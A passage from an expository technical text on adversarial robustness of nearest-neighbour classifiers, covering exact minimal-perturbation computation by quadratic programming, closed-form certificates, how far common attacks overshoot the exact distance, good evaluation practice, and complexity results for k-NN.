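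D(λ) = −½‖Σ λᵢaᵢ‖² − Σ λᵢbᵢ.

The minimum over all δ can't exceed the value of G at any particular δ. For any weights, and for any δ that satisfies the constraints, it follows that

D(λ) ≤ G(δ, λ) ≤ ½‖δ‖².

By weak duality, a change must have a size of at least √(2D(λ)) to bring the input as close to xⱼ as to every right-class point. Poorly chosen weights can make D small, which weakens the lower bound, or negative, which reduces it to zero, but the bound still holds.

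The dual problem is to choose the weights that maximize D. Strong duality means that this maximum equals the minimum of ½‖δ‖², so the best lower bound gives the exact distance. Wang and colleagues derive strong duality from Slater's condition, which requires some δ to satisfy every constraint as a strict inequality. The δ that moves the input onto xⱼ does this, unless a right-class training point lies at the same point.

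In the example, with λ₁ for (2, 2) and λ₂ for (0, −2), the dual function is

D(λ) = 4λ₁ + 6λ₂ − 4λ₁² − 4λ₁λ₂ − 10λ₂².

Its maximum is 13/9, at λ₁ = 7/18 and λ₂ = 2/9, so the lower bound is √(26/9) ≈ 1.700, as before. The weights also give the change, which is 7/18 × (2, −2) + 2/9 × (4, 2) = (5/3, −1/3).

An attack needs a feasible δ for only one wrong-class point, but a certificate needs a set of weights for every wrong-class point xⱼ, of which there are about 54,000 for an MNIST image. Each set of weights gives a lower bound, and the certificate is the smallest of these bounds. It can't leave out any xⱼ, because a tiny change to the input might be enough to reach that point.

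### The closed-form certificate

The simplest way to choose weights is to make one of them positive and leave the rest at zero. D is then a quadratic function of a single number, −½λᵢ²‖aᵢ‖² − λᵢbᵢ. It is largest at λᵢ = −bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖² if bᵢ is negative, and at zero otherwise. The resulting lower bound, √(2D), is

h(i, j) = max(‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖², 0) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

When z is closer to xᵢ than to xⱼ, this is the distance from z to their bisector. For each wrong-class point one can pick the right-class point that gives the largest bound, and the certificate is then the smallest result over the wrong-class points:

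L(z) = min over j of (max over i of h(i, j)).

We can also understand the formula without duality. To get closer to xⱼ than to every correct-class point, the input must cross the bisector between xⱼ and each of those points, so it must move at least as far as the most distant bisector. The attacker can choose the easiest xⱼ, so the formula takes the minimum over j.

This certificate is positive whenever the classifier is correct and there is no tie, because the nearest correct-class point is then closer than every xⱼ. So the certified error at radius 0 equals the clean error.

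In the example, the bisector with (2, 2) is 4/√8 = 1.414 away and the bisector with (0, −2) is 6/√20 = 1.342 away. There is only one wrong-class point, so the certificate is the larger of these distances, 1.414. This is less than the exact distance because the certificate is computed from one bisector at a time, and getting past both requires a larger perturbation. Without the training point (0, −2), the exact distance would also be 1.414, so adding that point makes the input harder to attack without changing the certificate.

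Neither the certificate nor the straight-line attack gives the right answer at every radius:

| Method | Distance | Error at radius 1.5? | Error at radius 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form certificate | 1.414 | Yes | Yes |
| Exact computation | 1.700 | No | Yes |
| Straight-line attack | 2.000 | No | No |

At radius 1.5, the certificate overestimates the robust error because it counts the input as an error, although no allowed change can fool the classifier. At radius 1.8, the attack underestimates the robust error because it misses the move to (5/3, −1/3), which is within the radius and would fool the classifier. An earlier paper had stated that the smallest harmful change always lies on a straight line from the input to a wrong-class training point. Wang and colleagues refute this with a similar drawing.

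On real data, the closed-form certificate is fairly close to the exact distance. For 100 correctly classified MNIST images, Wang and colleagues report a mean certificate of 1.370 and a mean exact distance of 1.491, so the certificate is about 8% too small on average. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, the means are 1.073 and 1.128, so the certificate is about 5% too small.

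However, the certificate doesn't save much time. It took 102 seconds for the 100 MNIST images, compared with 178 seconds for the exact method. Evaluating the formula requires going through every pair of a right-class and a wrong-class point, which is over 300 million pairs for one MNIST image. For Euclidean 1-NN, there is little reason to use the certificate instead of the exact method. It is more useful for speeding up the exact method and as a starting point for classifiers in which several neighbours vote.

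### From 54,000 programs to two or three

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be very slow. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve a single quadratic program with n = 6,000. At that rate, the 54,000 programs for one MNIST image would take more than twelve days. Three techniques make the exact method practical without changing the answer.

The first is to sort the wrong-class points by distance from the input and handle the nearest first, since a nearby point is more likely to allow a small harmful change. The algorithm therefore tends to find a good upper bound on ε\* early.

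That upper bound allows screening, which means skipping programs that can't improve on it. Suppose the smallest harmful change found so far has size 1.5. If the input is 1.6 away from the bisector between the next xⱼ and some right-class point, then moving the input closer to xⱼ than to that point takes a change of at least 1.6. The program for xⱼ can't improve on 1.5, so the algorithm skips it. One such bisector is enough, so the algorithm doesn't need to check every right-class point. Wang and colleagues checked only eight for each xⱼ.

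Sorting and screening together reduced the number of programs from about 54,000 to an average of 2.53 per MNIST image. Most of the reduction comes from screening, which alone lowered the average to 25.49. Sorting cut the mean running time from 36.7 to 8.3 seconds in a test that did not process images in parallel.

Screening can also shrink the programs that remain. If z is already on xⱼ's side of a bisector, and farther from the bisector than the length of the best δ, the best δ can't reach it. The constraint then has no effect and its weight is zero. The length of the best δ is at most ‖xⱼ − z‖, because moving the input onto xⱼ always works. The algorithm can use this upper bound before it knows the exact length, and will discard only weights that are certain to be zero.

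Greedy coordinate ascent then solves the dual of each remaining program. It starts with every weight at zero and changes one at a time. At each step it calculates the slope of D with respect to each weight,

gᵢ = −(aᵢ · δ + bᵢ), with δ = Σ λₖaₖ,

which is positive when the current δ violates constraint i. It chooses the weight with the largest slope, ignoring any part of a decrease that would take the weight below zero. It then replaces λᵢ with λᵢ + gᵢ/‖aᵢ‖², or with zero if that is negative. In the example, the first four updates are as follows.

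| Update | λ₁ | λ₂ | Lower bound | Current δ | Does δ fool the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.342 | (1.20, 0.60) | No |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 1.667 | (1.90, −0.10) | Yes, at size 1.903 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.696 | (1.62, −0.24) | No |
| 4 | 0.385 | 0.23 | 1.699 | (1.69, −0.31) | Yes, at size 1.718 |

After the first update, the lower bound is the distance to one bisector. After the second update, it exceeds the closed-form certificate of 1.414 because two weights are positive. After the fourth update, the exact distance must lie between 1.699 and 1.718. Apart from rounding errors, the lower bound is valid no matter when the algorithm stops.

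Greedy coordinate ascent suits these programs because few of the weights end up positive. A weight can be positive only if the best δ ends exactly on the corresponding bisector. In 100 MNIST subproblems, an average of about 50 out of several thousand weights were positive. On a tenth of the MNIST training set, the method was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers.

### From distances to robust error

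Once the algorithm has found ε\* for every test input, we can compute the true robust error at any radius by counting, without running the algorithm again. In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang and colleagues report the following exact errors for Euclidean 1-NN on 1,000 test images from each dataset.

| ℓ2 radius | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.381 |
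| 1.0 | 0.274 | 0.606 |
| 1.5 | 0.521 | 0.790 |
| 2.0 | 0.788 | 0.879 |
| 2.5 | 0.945 | 0.943 |

For about half of the MNIST images, a change of size 1.5 or less is enough to make the classifier fail. The classifier is much less robust on Fashion-MNIST at small radii, but by radius 2.5 its robust error is about 94% on both datasets.

The same paper extends the exact method to ARML and the other learned distances. The squared terms in δ still cancel, so the constraints remain linear and only the coefficients of the quadratic program change.

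### Other norms and limits on the input

The constraints describe where the classifier fails, and the norm of the attacker affects only the quantity to minimise. For an ℓ∞ attacker, that quantity is the largest absolute entry of δ, which a linear program can represent with one extra variable v:

minimise v subject to aᵢ · δ + bᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and −v ≤ δₘ ≤ v for every coordinate m.

For ℓ1, each coordinate has a variable uₘ with −uₘ ≤ δₘ ≤ uₘ, and the program minimises the sum of the uₘ. Linear programs also have duals with the same properties, so the best upper bound from an attack and the best lower bound from a certificate still both equal the exact distance.

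In the planar example, the exact ℓ∞ distance is 5/3, again attained at (5/3, −1/3). The exact ℓ1 distance is 2, attained at every point on the segment from (5/3, −1/3) to (2, 0), so the straight-line attack is optimal in ℓ1 but not in ℓ2.

Wang and colleagues used the ℓ∞ version to compute a robust error of 27.06% for 1-NN on MNIST at radius 0.1, and 78.25% on Fashion-MNIST. The clean errors in that experiment were 3.41% and 23.47%.

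Wang and colleagues' quadratic program doesn't limit pixel values, so its answer is exact for an attacker who may use any real numbers. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the true distance may be larger, and the program's answer is only a certificate. Adding the inequalities 0 ≤ zₘ + δₘ ≤ 1 for every pixel would make it exact again, and because they are linear, the problem would remain a convex quadratic program.

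The problem can lose its simple structure when the classifier itself uses a non-Euclidean distance. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies the same minimal changes as a way to explain a classifier's decisions, and confirms that the problem takes polynomial time for Euclidean 1-NN. But if the classifier's distances and the attacker's changes are both measured in the ℓ1 norm, deciding whether a harmful change exists within a given radius is NP-complete, even with one training point per class.

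Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that in one coordinate the input has the value 0, the right-class point 4.8 and the wrong-class point 5. As the attacker raises the coordinate from 0 to 4.8, the input approaches both points equally and the attacker gains nothing. Only the last 0.2 favours the wrong class. The attacker must make most of the change to a coordinate before getting any benefit from it, and has to choose which coordinates are worth changing. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit.

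The problem is also NP-complete if every feature must be 0 or 1, as in a black-and-white image. Barceló and colleagues measure distance there by the number of features that differ, which equals the squared Euclidean distance for such inputs. The classifier is therefore the same as Euclidean 1-NN, and the difficulty comes entirely from forbidding values between 0 and 1. Exact answers can still be feasible for data sets of moderate size. Using general-purpose solvers, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for data with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes.

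## Attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers and how far they miss

Researchers can compute the exact distance ε\* for 1-NN, so they can measure how far each attack overshoots it. The main families of attack differ in whether they choose a direction using other training examples, a gradient, only the predicted labels, or the geometry of the Voronoi cells.

### Moving towards another class

The simplest attack picks a training example of a wrong class and moves the input straight towards it until the label changes, using binary search to find that point. The attack always succeeds, because an input that reaches the example takes its label, but the perturbation can be much larger than necessary.

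Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the only right-class training point is at (3, 0) and the only wrong-class point is at (3, 1). The decision boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.5, so the shortest change that reaches it is a move of 0.5 straight up. The attack instead moves the input towards (3, 1) and reaches the boundary at (1.5, 0.5), after a move of 1.58. If the training points are at (30, 0) and (30, 1), the shortest change is still 0.5, but the attack moves the input by about 15, mostly parallel to the boundary. Wang and colleagues use a similar drawing to show that the overshoot has no upper limit. Trying ten wrong-class examples and keeping the smallest change helps, but the best direction may not point at any training example.

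Another version moves the input towards the mean of all the training examples of a wrong class. This ignores the wrong-class examples close to the input and can fail completely. If two classes lie on concentric circles, the mean of the outer class is the common centre. Moving an input from the inner circle towards the centre takes it farther from the outer class, and its label never changes.

### Gradients from a smooth substitute

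A gradient attack can use the smoothed copy of 1-NN introduced earlier, which takes a weighted vote of all the training points. A point at distance r has weight exp(−r²/T), where the attacker chooses the width T. A large T gives useful gradients but can move the decision boundary. Suppose an input has one red neighbour at distance 1 and three blue ones at distance 1.2. With T = 1, blue gets 66% of the vote, although 1-NN predicts red. With T = 0.1, red gets 96%, matching 1-NN, but the gradient is weak because small changes to the input barely affect such a one-sided vote. The attacker must check every result on the original classifier, because a change that alters the smoothed copy's prediction might not alter 1-NN's.

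Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, use a different substitute. Their attack selects a few training examples g₁, …, gₘ as guides and looks for the δ that minimises

c‖δ‖² + Σ max{wᵢ(‖gᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0}.

The weight wᵢ is 1 for a wrong-class guide and −1 for a right-class guide. The threshold η is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest neighbour. A wrong-class guide stops adding to the sum once it is closer than η, and a right-class guide once it is farther than η. The tiny constant Δ prevents ties, and a binary search sets c, which controls how strongly the attack favours small changes.

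In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner published a weaker version of this attack that fixed the guides and the threshold at the start. As the input moved, its nearest neighbours changed, and the formula no longer described the classifier well. The new version recalculates the guides and the threshold every 20 steps. It also adds guides from the right class and starts from three nearby wrong-class examples as well as from the input.

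Sitawarin and Wagner tested the attacks on images of the digits 3 and 5, with 2,000 for training and 200 for testing. For 1-NN, the exact mean distance was 2.475. The old attack's mean was 3.434, which is 39% too large, and the new attack's was 2.748, or 11% too large. Both attacks are of the same kind, and the improvement came from changes that an outside reader might consider minor.

### Distances as class scores

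AutoAttack, published by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two follow gradients and adjust their own step sizes, one repeatedly approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface, and one tries random square patches without using gradients. AutoAttack needs the classifier to give every class a score, with the highest score determining the label.

A nearest-neighbour or prototype classifier can supply such scores by setting the score of class c to minus the distance from the input to the nearest reference point of that class. The class with the nearest reference point then has the highest score, so the predicted labels stay the same. Unlike the labels, the scores change gradually as the input moves, which gives the attack a direction to follow.

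With squared Euclidean distances, the gradient of the wrong score minus the right score is 2(x⁻ − x⁺), where x⁺ is the nearest right-class point and x⁻ is the nearest wrong-class point. This direction is perpendicular to the bisector of the two points, so the attack takes the shortest route to the bisector, unlike an attack that moves straight towards x⁻. The direction changes when another training point becomes the nearest of its class. In the three-point example used earlier for the exact method, small steps of this kind zigzag to the exact answer.

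With thousands of training points, the attack can still miss. It may move toward the nearest wrong-class point when another wrong-class point's cell is easier to reach, or its steps may be too large to follow a narrow gap between bisectors.

The scale of the scores can also affect gradient attacks. Suppose the squared distances to the right and wrong classes are 30 and 60. The cross-entropy loss, which one of the gradient attacks uses, converts these scores into probabilities and gives the wrong class about 10⁻¹³. Rounding can then make the gradient zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant avoids this without changing any predicted label. The standard version of AutoAttack also includes a loss that needs scores for at least four classes, so two-class data require a different setting.

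### Attacks that see only labels

A decision-based attack queries the classifier and uses only the predicted labels. Boundary Attack, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues (2018), starts from a point that the classifier gets wrong and moves towards the original input. It tries small random steps and keeps those that reduce the distance while the label stays wrong. A method by Minhao Cheng and colleagues (2019) searches for the direction in which the input has to move least before its label changes. It measures this distance by binary search for each direction it tries, then adjusts the direction to shorten the distance.

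These attacks work on any classifier, including one with no gradient or scores. But they improve a harmful change step by step, so they can stop at a point on the boundary that is closer to the input than the points around it but not the closest overall. The boundary of 1-NN is made of many flat pieces that meet at corners, so it can have many such points. The attacks may also need very many queries.

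Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tried an even simpler label-only attack. They moved every test image towards the input until it was within the allowed radius, then ran the classifier on the result. On a neural network trained to resist attacks on MNIST, this reduced accuracy to 90.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The best attack known at the time, which had full access to the network, reduced it to 88.8%.

### Searching nearby cells

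An attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers can work directly with the cells. The approximate region-based attack of Yang and colleagues finds the wrong-class training points closest to the input, computes the exact nearest point in each one's cell, and keeps the smallest change. They found that searching 50 cells was enough for good results. The attack always returns a change that causes a misclassification, because each cell it searches has a single label and contains a wrong-class training point.

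The attack misses when the nearest wrong-class cell belongs to a training point outside the chosen 50. This can happen because cells can be long and thin, so a distant training point's cell may extend close to the input. Solving Wang and colleagues' quadratic programs for only the nearest one or ten wrong-class points gives a similar attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues instead search outwards from the cell that contains the input, examining neighbouring cells in order of distance until they find one with a different label. The straight line from the input to the nearest harmful point passes only through cells that are no farther away than that point, so a search that examined every cell in order would find the nearest harmful point. For k above 1, the cells form a higher-order Voronoi diagram and are usually too numerous for a complete search, so the practical version uses approximations and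 may return a larger change than necessary.

### The attacks against the exact distance

Wang and colleagues ran several of these attacks on 1-NN with 100 correctly classified images from each of two data sets. They tuned every attack until it succeeded on all the images, so each mean covers the same inputs. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distances, with the difference from the exact value in brackets.

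| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 1.370 (−8%) | 1.073 (−5%) |
| Exact distance | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Ten nearest quadratic programs | 1.491 (0%) | 1.128 (0%) |
| Nearest quadratic program | 1.530 (+3%) | 1.142 (+1%) |
| Smooth substitute | 1.616 (+8%) | 1.264 (+12%) |
| Straight line, best of ten | 1.755 (+18%) | 1.413 (+25%) |
| Straight line, one example | 1.851 (+24%) | 1.446 (+28%) |
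| Class mean | 4.561 (+206%) | 4.179 (+270%) |

Solving ten quadratic programs gave the exact mean to three decimal places on both data sets. But the attack alone could not show that its answers were exact, because it did not rule out smaller changes involving the other wrong-class points.

The weaker attacks saved little time. For all 100 MNIST images, the exact method took 178 seconds, the substitute attack 164, and the straight-line attack with ten attempts 512. The class-mean attack took 41 seconds, but the attack that solves one quadratic program took 44 and was far more accurate.

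Yang and colleagues compared attacks on nine two-class data sets under the ℓ∞ norm, again with 100 correctly classified inputs from each. They reduced the image data to 25 features. The following table shows each attack's mean distance divided by the exact one.

| Attack on 1-NN | Best data set | Worst data set |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby cells | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| Straight line | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Labels only (Cheng and colleagues) | 1.4 | 4.8 |
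| Smooth substitute | 1.5 | 6.4 |

The overshoot is much larger here than in Wang and colleagues' tests. The straight-line attack beat the substitute attack on eight of the nine data sets, but did worse than it on both of Wang and colleagues' data sets. The norm, the data and the attack settings all differ between the two experiments, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. Still, the results show that an attack's overshoot on one problem is a poor guide to its overshoot on another. Only the attacks that search cells came close to the exact distance in both experiments.

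### From a mean distance to an error rate

The attack-based error depends on how many of the changes fall within a given radius, so an 8% overshoot in the mean distance does not imply that this error is 8% too low.

If an attack always finds a perturbation c times as large as the smallest adversarial one, ε\*, it succeeds within radius ε only when cε\* ≤ ε. Its attack-based error at ε is therefore the true robust error at the smaller radius ε/c. With c = 1.24, the attack-based error at radius 1.5 is the true error at radius 1.21.

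The next table gives rough estimates of the effect, based on Wang and colleagues' exact errors for 1-NN on 1,000 MNIST images. Each estimate applies the attack's average factor to every image and interpolates between the exact errors.

| Attack | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robust error | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Smooth substitute | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Straight line, best of ten | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
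| Straight line, one example | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Class mean | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

These errors are illustrative, not measured, because the real overshoot varies from image to image. They suggest that at radius 1.5 even the substitute attack would miss about 6 in every 100 images, and the straight-line attack with one example would miss about 14. The same overshoot causes the most misses when many images have an exact distance just below the radius, and far fewer when the radius is so small or so large that few images are near the threshold.

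How much an attack's overestimate varies between images can matter more than its mean. Suppose the smallest adversarial change has size 1.4 for each of ten images. One attack finds a change of size 1.54 for every image, and another finds 1.4 for nine of them and 2.8 for the tenth. Both have a mean of 1.54, which is 10% too large. At radius 1.5, the true error is 100%, but the first attack gives 0% and the second gives 90%.

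Means are also misleading when an attack sometimes fails. If a paper averages only the successful changes, it leaves out the inputs that were hardest for the attack. Error at a fixed radius avoids this problem because it includes every input and counts a failed attack as no error.

### An attack made for another classifier

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments on MNIST show that a classifier can appear robust because the attack was aimed at a different model. They made adversarial images for a neural network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, then gave the same images to a nearest-neighbour classifier. At a radius of 0.5, the network had 0% accuracy and the nearest-neighbour classifier had 78%.

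They then wrote an attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier. At each step, it finds the input's nearest neighbours and moves the input away from those in the true class and towards the others. The attack fooled that classifier but not the network. Each classifier therefore looked more robust on images made to fool the other, and neither transferred attack gave a good estimate of robust error.

Wang and colleagues' exact results suggest that the 78% was very misleading. They found a robust error of 27% for 1-NN at an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.1. Robust error can't fall as the radius grows, so robust accuracy at 0.5 would be at most 73%, and probably far lower. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the exact calculation allowed pixel values outside the valid range.

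Some of the images that fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier in the successful attack had begun to look like digits of the new class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell think most people would read one of them as an 8, while the network classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence. In such cases the changed label may be correct.

A comparison made with weak attacks can still reach the right conclusion. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposes a version of 1-NN that works on an edited training set, and reports that it is at least about as robust as ordinary 1-NN. Yang and colleagues object that the original tests used only suboptimal attacks. When they repeated the comparison with the exact method, the edited classifier had a larger mean distance on all nine data sets, but on three of them the difference was only 5% or 6%. A weak attack could easily have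 reversed such a small difference by overshooting 20% on one classifier and 30% on the other.

### Attacking the wrong loss

An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. Khan and colleagues reported in 2026 that they had made this mistake in preliminary experiments.

Their classifier passes an image through a neural network and then finds the prototype nearest to the network's output. During training, they add a penalty, the Lipschitz loss, when the network stretches the distance between an image and a slightly noisy copy too much. The penalty is meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes and is not used during classification.

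A gradient attack raises a loss to try to make the classifier wrong. Khan and colleagues mistakenly let the attack raise the sum of the classification loss and the penalty, so the gradient no longer pointed towards a wrong label. Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases the classification loss at a rate of 1 but lowers the weighted penalty at a rate of 5. The attack should raise the pixel to increase the classification loss, but the mistaken version lowers it because the combined rate is −4.

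Attacking the whole training loss made the classifier look much more robust than it was, though Khan and colleagues do not give figures. In their main experiments, they attacked only the classification part of the loss, and they warn other researchers about the mistake. It is easy to make because training code often returns the whole loss as a single number. It is also hard to notice, since the attack runs normally but finds fewer failures.

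### The case for attacks

Attacks can miss a lot, but they apply to many classifiers for which no useful certificate exists. Sitawarin and Wagner, for example, attack classifiers that run k-NN on the internal features of a neural network. The cell-based method can't handle these classifiers, because a flat wall between two cells in the feature space can correspond to a complicated surface in the space of images. A gradient attack can instead follow the gradient through the network.

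A successful attack, unlike a missing certificate, provides an example of the classifier failing. Anyone can verify the failure by measuring the size of the change and running the classifier on the altered input.

Attacks can also show how loose a certificate could be, even when the exact result is unknown. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests, the mean certificate was 1.370 and the substitute attack's mean was 1.616, so the true mean had to lie between them. Replacing the substitute attack with the ten quadratic programs lowered the upper limit to 1.491, which meant that the mean certificate was at most 8% below the true mean.

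### Good practice

An attack should be adaptive, meaning that it targets the classifier's actual decision rule, including any preprocessing of the input. An attack on 1-NN should use the stored training examples, while an attack on a network with prototypes should pass gradients through the network and leave out terms that matter only in training. Khan and colleagues also convert each image back to ordinary pixel values before attacking it, so that the radius and the limits on valid pixels have their intended meaning.

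An attack that doesn't search hard enough also underestimates robust error. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, Khan and colleagues' most robust classifier was about 81% accurate under a single-step attack and about 53% accurate under a 40-step attack. Reporting only the single-step result would have put the robust error at 19% instead of at least 47%.

Repeating an attack helps show whether its results are stable. Khan and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes misclassification, twice on the same set of photographs. For a linear classifier, the mean distance rose from 0.36 to 0.46 between runs, although the setting they had changed did not affect that classifier. They attribute part of the variation to the attack. They list as limitations that their main tests used only one random start per attack and did not include AutoAttack.

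Several different attacks are safer than one. Researchers should combine them separately for each input, counting the input as broken if any attack succeeds. Suppose two attacks find changes of the following sizes:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

At radius 1, each attack alone gives an error of one third, but together they give two thirds. Choosing the attack with the higher overall error would miss one of the failures.

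AutoAttack combines its four attacks in this way. Khan and colleagues report that Croce and Hein used it to retest 49 published defences and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. AutoAttack is a useful minimum, but its standard attacks don't use Voronoi cells, so a test of a nearest-neighbour classifier should also include a cell-based attack.

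Weak attacks can also change which classifier appears more robust. Sitawarin and Wagner tested a classifier that applies k-NN to the features of a network trained on attacked images. Their old attack gave it a mean distance of 2.93, above the 2.83 that the Carlini–Wagner attack gave for the network alone. Their new attack lowered the figure to 2.30, so the apparent benefit of adding k-NN came from the weakness of the old attack.

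Some simple checks can expose a faulty attack. The classifier's measured error under attack should not fall as the radius grows, and it should reach 100% at a very large radius, because the attacker can then turn the input into a training example of another class. The original classifier should still misclassify every reported adversarial image after it is saved and reloaded, and the image should stay within the radius and the pixel limits.

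For Euclidean 1-NN, the best check on an attack is the exact distance. When a classifier has no exact method, researchers can first test the attack on 1-NN with the same data and norm, as Sitawarin and Wagner did before testing larger values of k. If the attack finds distances far above the exact ones on 1-NN, its results on a harder classifier deserve little weight until it is improved. A good result on 1-NN is encouraging but does not guarantee that the attack will be as accurate when several neighbours vote.

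## Certified bounds when several neighbours vote

To fool a 1-NN classifier, an attacker needs one wrong-class training point to be at least as close to the input as every right-class point. When k neighbours vote, the attacker needs a majority of them to be wrong-class points. Below, k is odd and k′ = (k + 1)/2 is the smallest majority, so k′ is 2 for 3-NN and 6 for 11-NN.

### Why enumeration becomes impossible

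With two classes, 3-NN is wrong when at least two of the three nearest neighbours belong to the wrong class. The third may belong to the right class and may even be the closest, so an attacker can choose two wrong-class points to approach and one right-class point to ignore. The perturbed input must be at least as close to both chosen points as to every other right-class point.

For general k, the attacker chooses k′ wrong-class points and ignores k′ − 1 right-class points. Wang and colleagues show that each choice gives a convex quadratic program of the same kind as for 1-NN, and that the smallest answer over all the choices is ε\*. An MNIST image has about 6,000 training points of its own class and 54,000 of other classes. The numbers below count the nine other digits as one class.

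| k | Programs | Constraints in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 9 trillion | 12,000 |
| 5 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 18,000 |
| 11 | 2 × 10⁴² | 36,000 |

For 1-NN, the exact method discards almost all of the 54,000 programs after a quick check of each, but 11-NN has too many programs for any computer to list.

The count grows roughly as nᵏ for n training points. Barceló and colleagues prove that the Euclidean problem takes polynomial time for every fixed k, but this guarantee has little practical value when the exponent is 11. They also show that the growth with k is probably unavoidable. The problem is NP-complete if k is part of the input, and even a running time of the form f(k) · nᶜ, with the same exponent c for every k, would contradict a widely held assumption in complexity theory.

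Their proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a given number of nodes that are all connected to each other. They turn the nodes into training points and place connected nodes slightly closer together than unconnected ones. An attacker who needs k′ votes has to approach k′ points at once, and the change required is smallest when those points are all close to one another. One can therefore tell from the size of the smallest harmful change whether the network has a clique of k′ nodes.

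For some threat models, checking robustness becomes much harder once k exceeds 1. One example is an attacker who may change only certain features, but by any amount. If the classifier uses ℓ1 distance, or if every feature must be 0 or 1, a polynomial-time method can decide whether this attacker can change a 1-NN label. Barceló and colleagues prove that the same question is coNP-complete for 3-NN and every larger fixed odd k, so a fast general method is very unlikely. Under Euclidean distance with real-valued features, the question can still be decided in polynomial time for each fixed k.

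*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys complexity results for finding the smallest change that alters a classifier's output. It also proves that in some settings, including k-NN with yes/no features, even a nearly smallest change is hard to compute. These worst-case results make it unlikely that any fast attack is always close to optimal in those settings, but an attack may still do well on typical data.

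### A certificate from sorted bisector distances

Wang and colleagues avoid the enumeration with a lower bound that covers all the attacker's choices. It uses the same quantity as the 1-NN certificate, h(i, j). For a right-class point xᵢ and a wrong-class point xⱼ, this is the distance from the input to their bisector, or zero if the input is at least as close to xⱼ as to xᵢ.

Suppose the attacker chooses k′ wrong-class points and ignores k′ − 1 right-class points. The input must reach the bisector between each chosen point and each remaining right-class point, so the change is at least the largest of the distances from the original input to these bisectors.

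For a single wrong-class point xⱼ, the attacker gains most by ignoring the k′ − 1 right-class points with the most distant bisectors. The change must still be at least as large as the k′-th largest bisector distance, denoted Dⱼ.

The attacker needs k′ wrong-class points, and would like them all to have small values of Dⱼ. Even the best choice, the k′ points with the smallest values, includes the k′-th smallest. It follows that

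L(z) = k′-th smallest over j of (k′-th largest over i of h(i, j))

is never larger than ε\*. With k = 1, this is the closed-form certificate for 1-NN.

In this example, k = 3, so k′ = 2. The input is at 0 on a line, the right-class points are at −2, −1 and 1, and the wrong-class points are at −6, 4 and 5. On a line, the bisector of two points is their midpoint. The table gives the distance from the input to the midpoint of each pair.

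| Wrong-class point | With −2 | With −1 | With 1 | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −6 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The second smallest value in the last column is 2, so the certificate is 2, which is also the exact distance. When the input reaches position 2, its two nearest neighbours are 1 and 4, and −1 and 5 tie for third.

The certificate can also be far too small. Suppose the input is still at 0, but the right-class points are at −1 and 1 and the wrong-class points are at −4 and 4. For each wrong-class point the two bisector distances are 1.5 and 2.5, so the certificate is 1.5. But no perturbation can make the classifier wrong. However far the input moves to the right, −1 and 1 remain closer than −4, so they always outvote 4. By symmetry, the same is true when it moves to the left.

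Two simplifications cause this error. The formula treats the wrong-class points separately, although the attacker can't move towards both −4 and 4. It also allows a different ignored point for each, 1 for the point at 4 and −1 for the point at −4, whereas a real attacker must ignore the same point for both. Neither problem arises for 1-NN, where the attacker needs only one wrong-class point and ignores nothing. The 1-NN certificate is loose only because it uses one bisector at a time, and the k-NN certificate also has this weakness.

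The time needed to compute the certificate does not depend on k. The calculation uses the same pairs of a right-class and a wrong-class point as for 1-NN, even if k is 101. Picking the sixth largest value from a list takes about as long as picking the second largest. Leaving out some right-class points saves time and still gives a valid certificate, though it may be smaller.

With more than two classes, the certificate treats all the wrong classes as one. It is still valid, because the right class always wins if it has at least k′ votes, but it is looser, because the right class can also win with fewer. With 11 neighbours and ten classes, for example, two votes are enough if each of the other nine classes has one. The certificate can therefore be zero for a correctly classified image, as in the earlier example of the 4s, 7s and 9s.

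### Other certificates for k-NN

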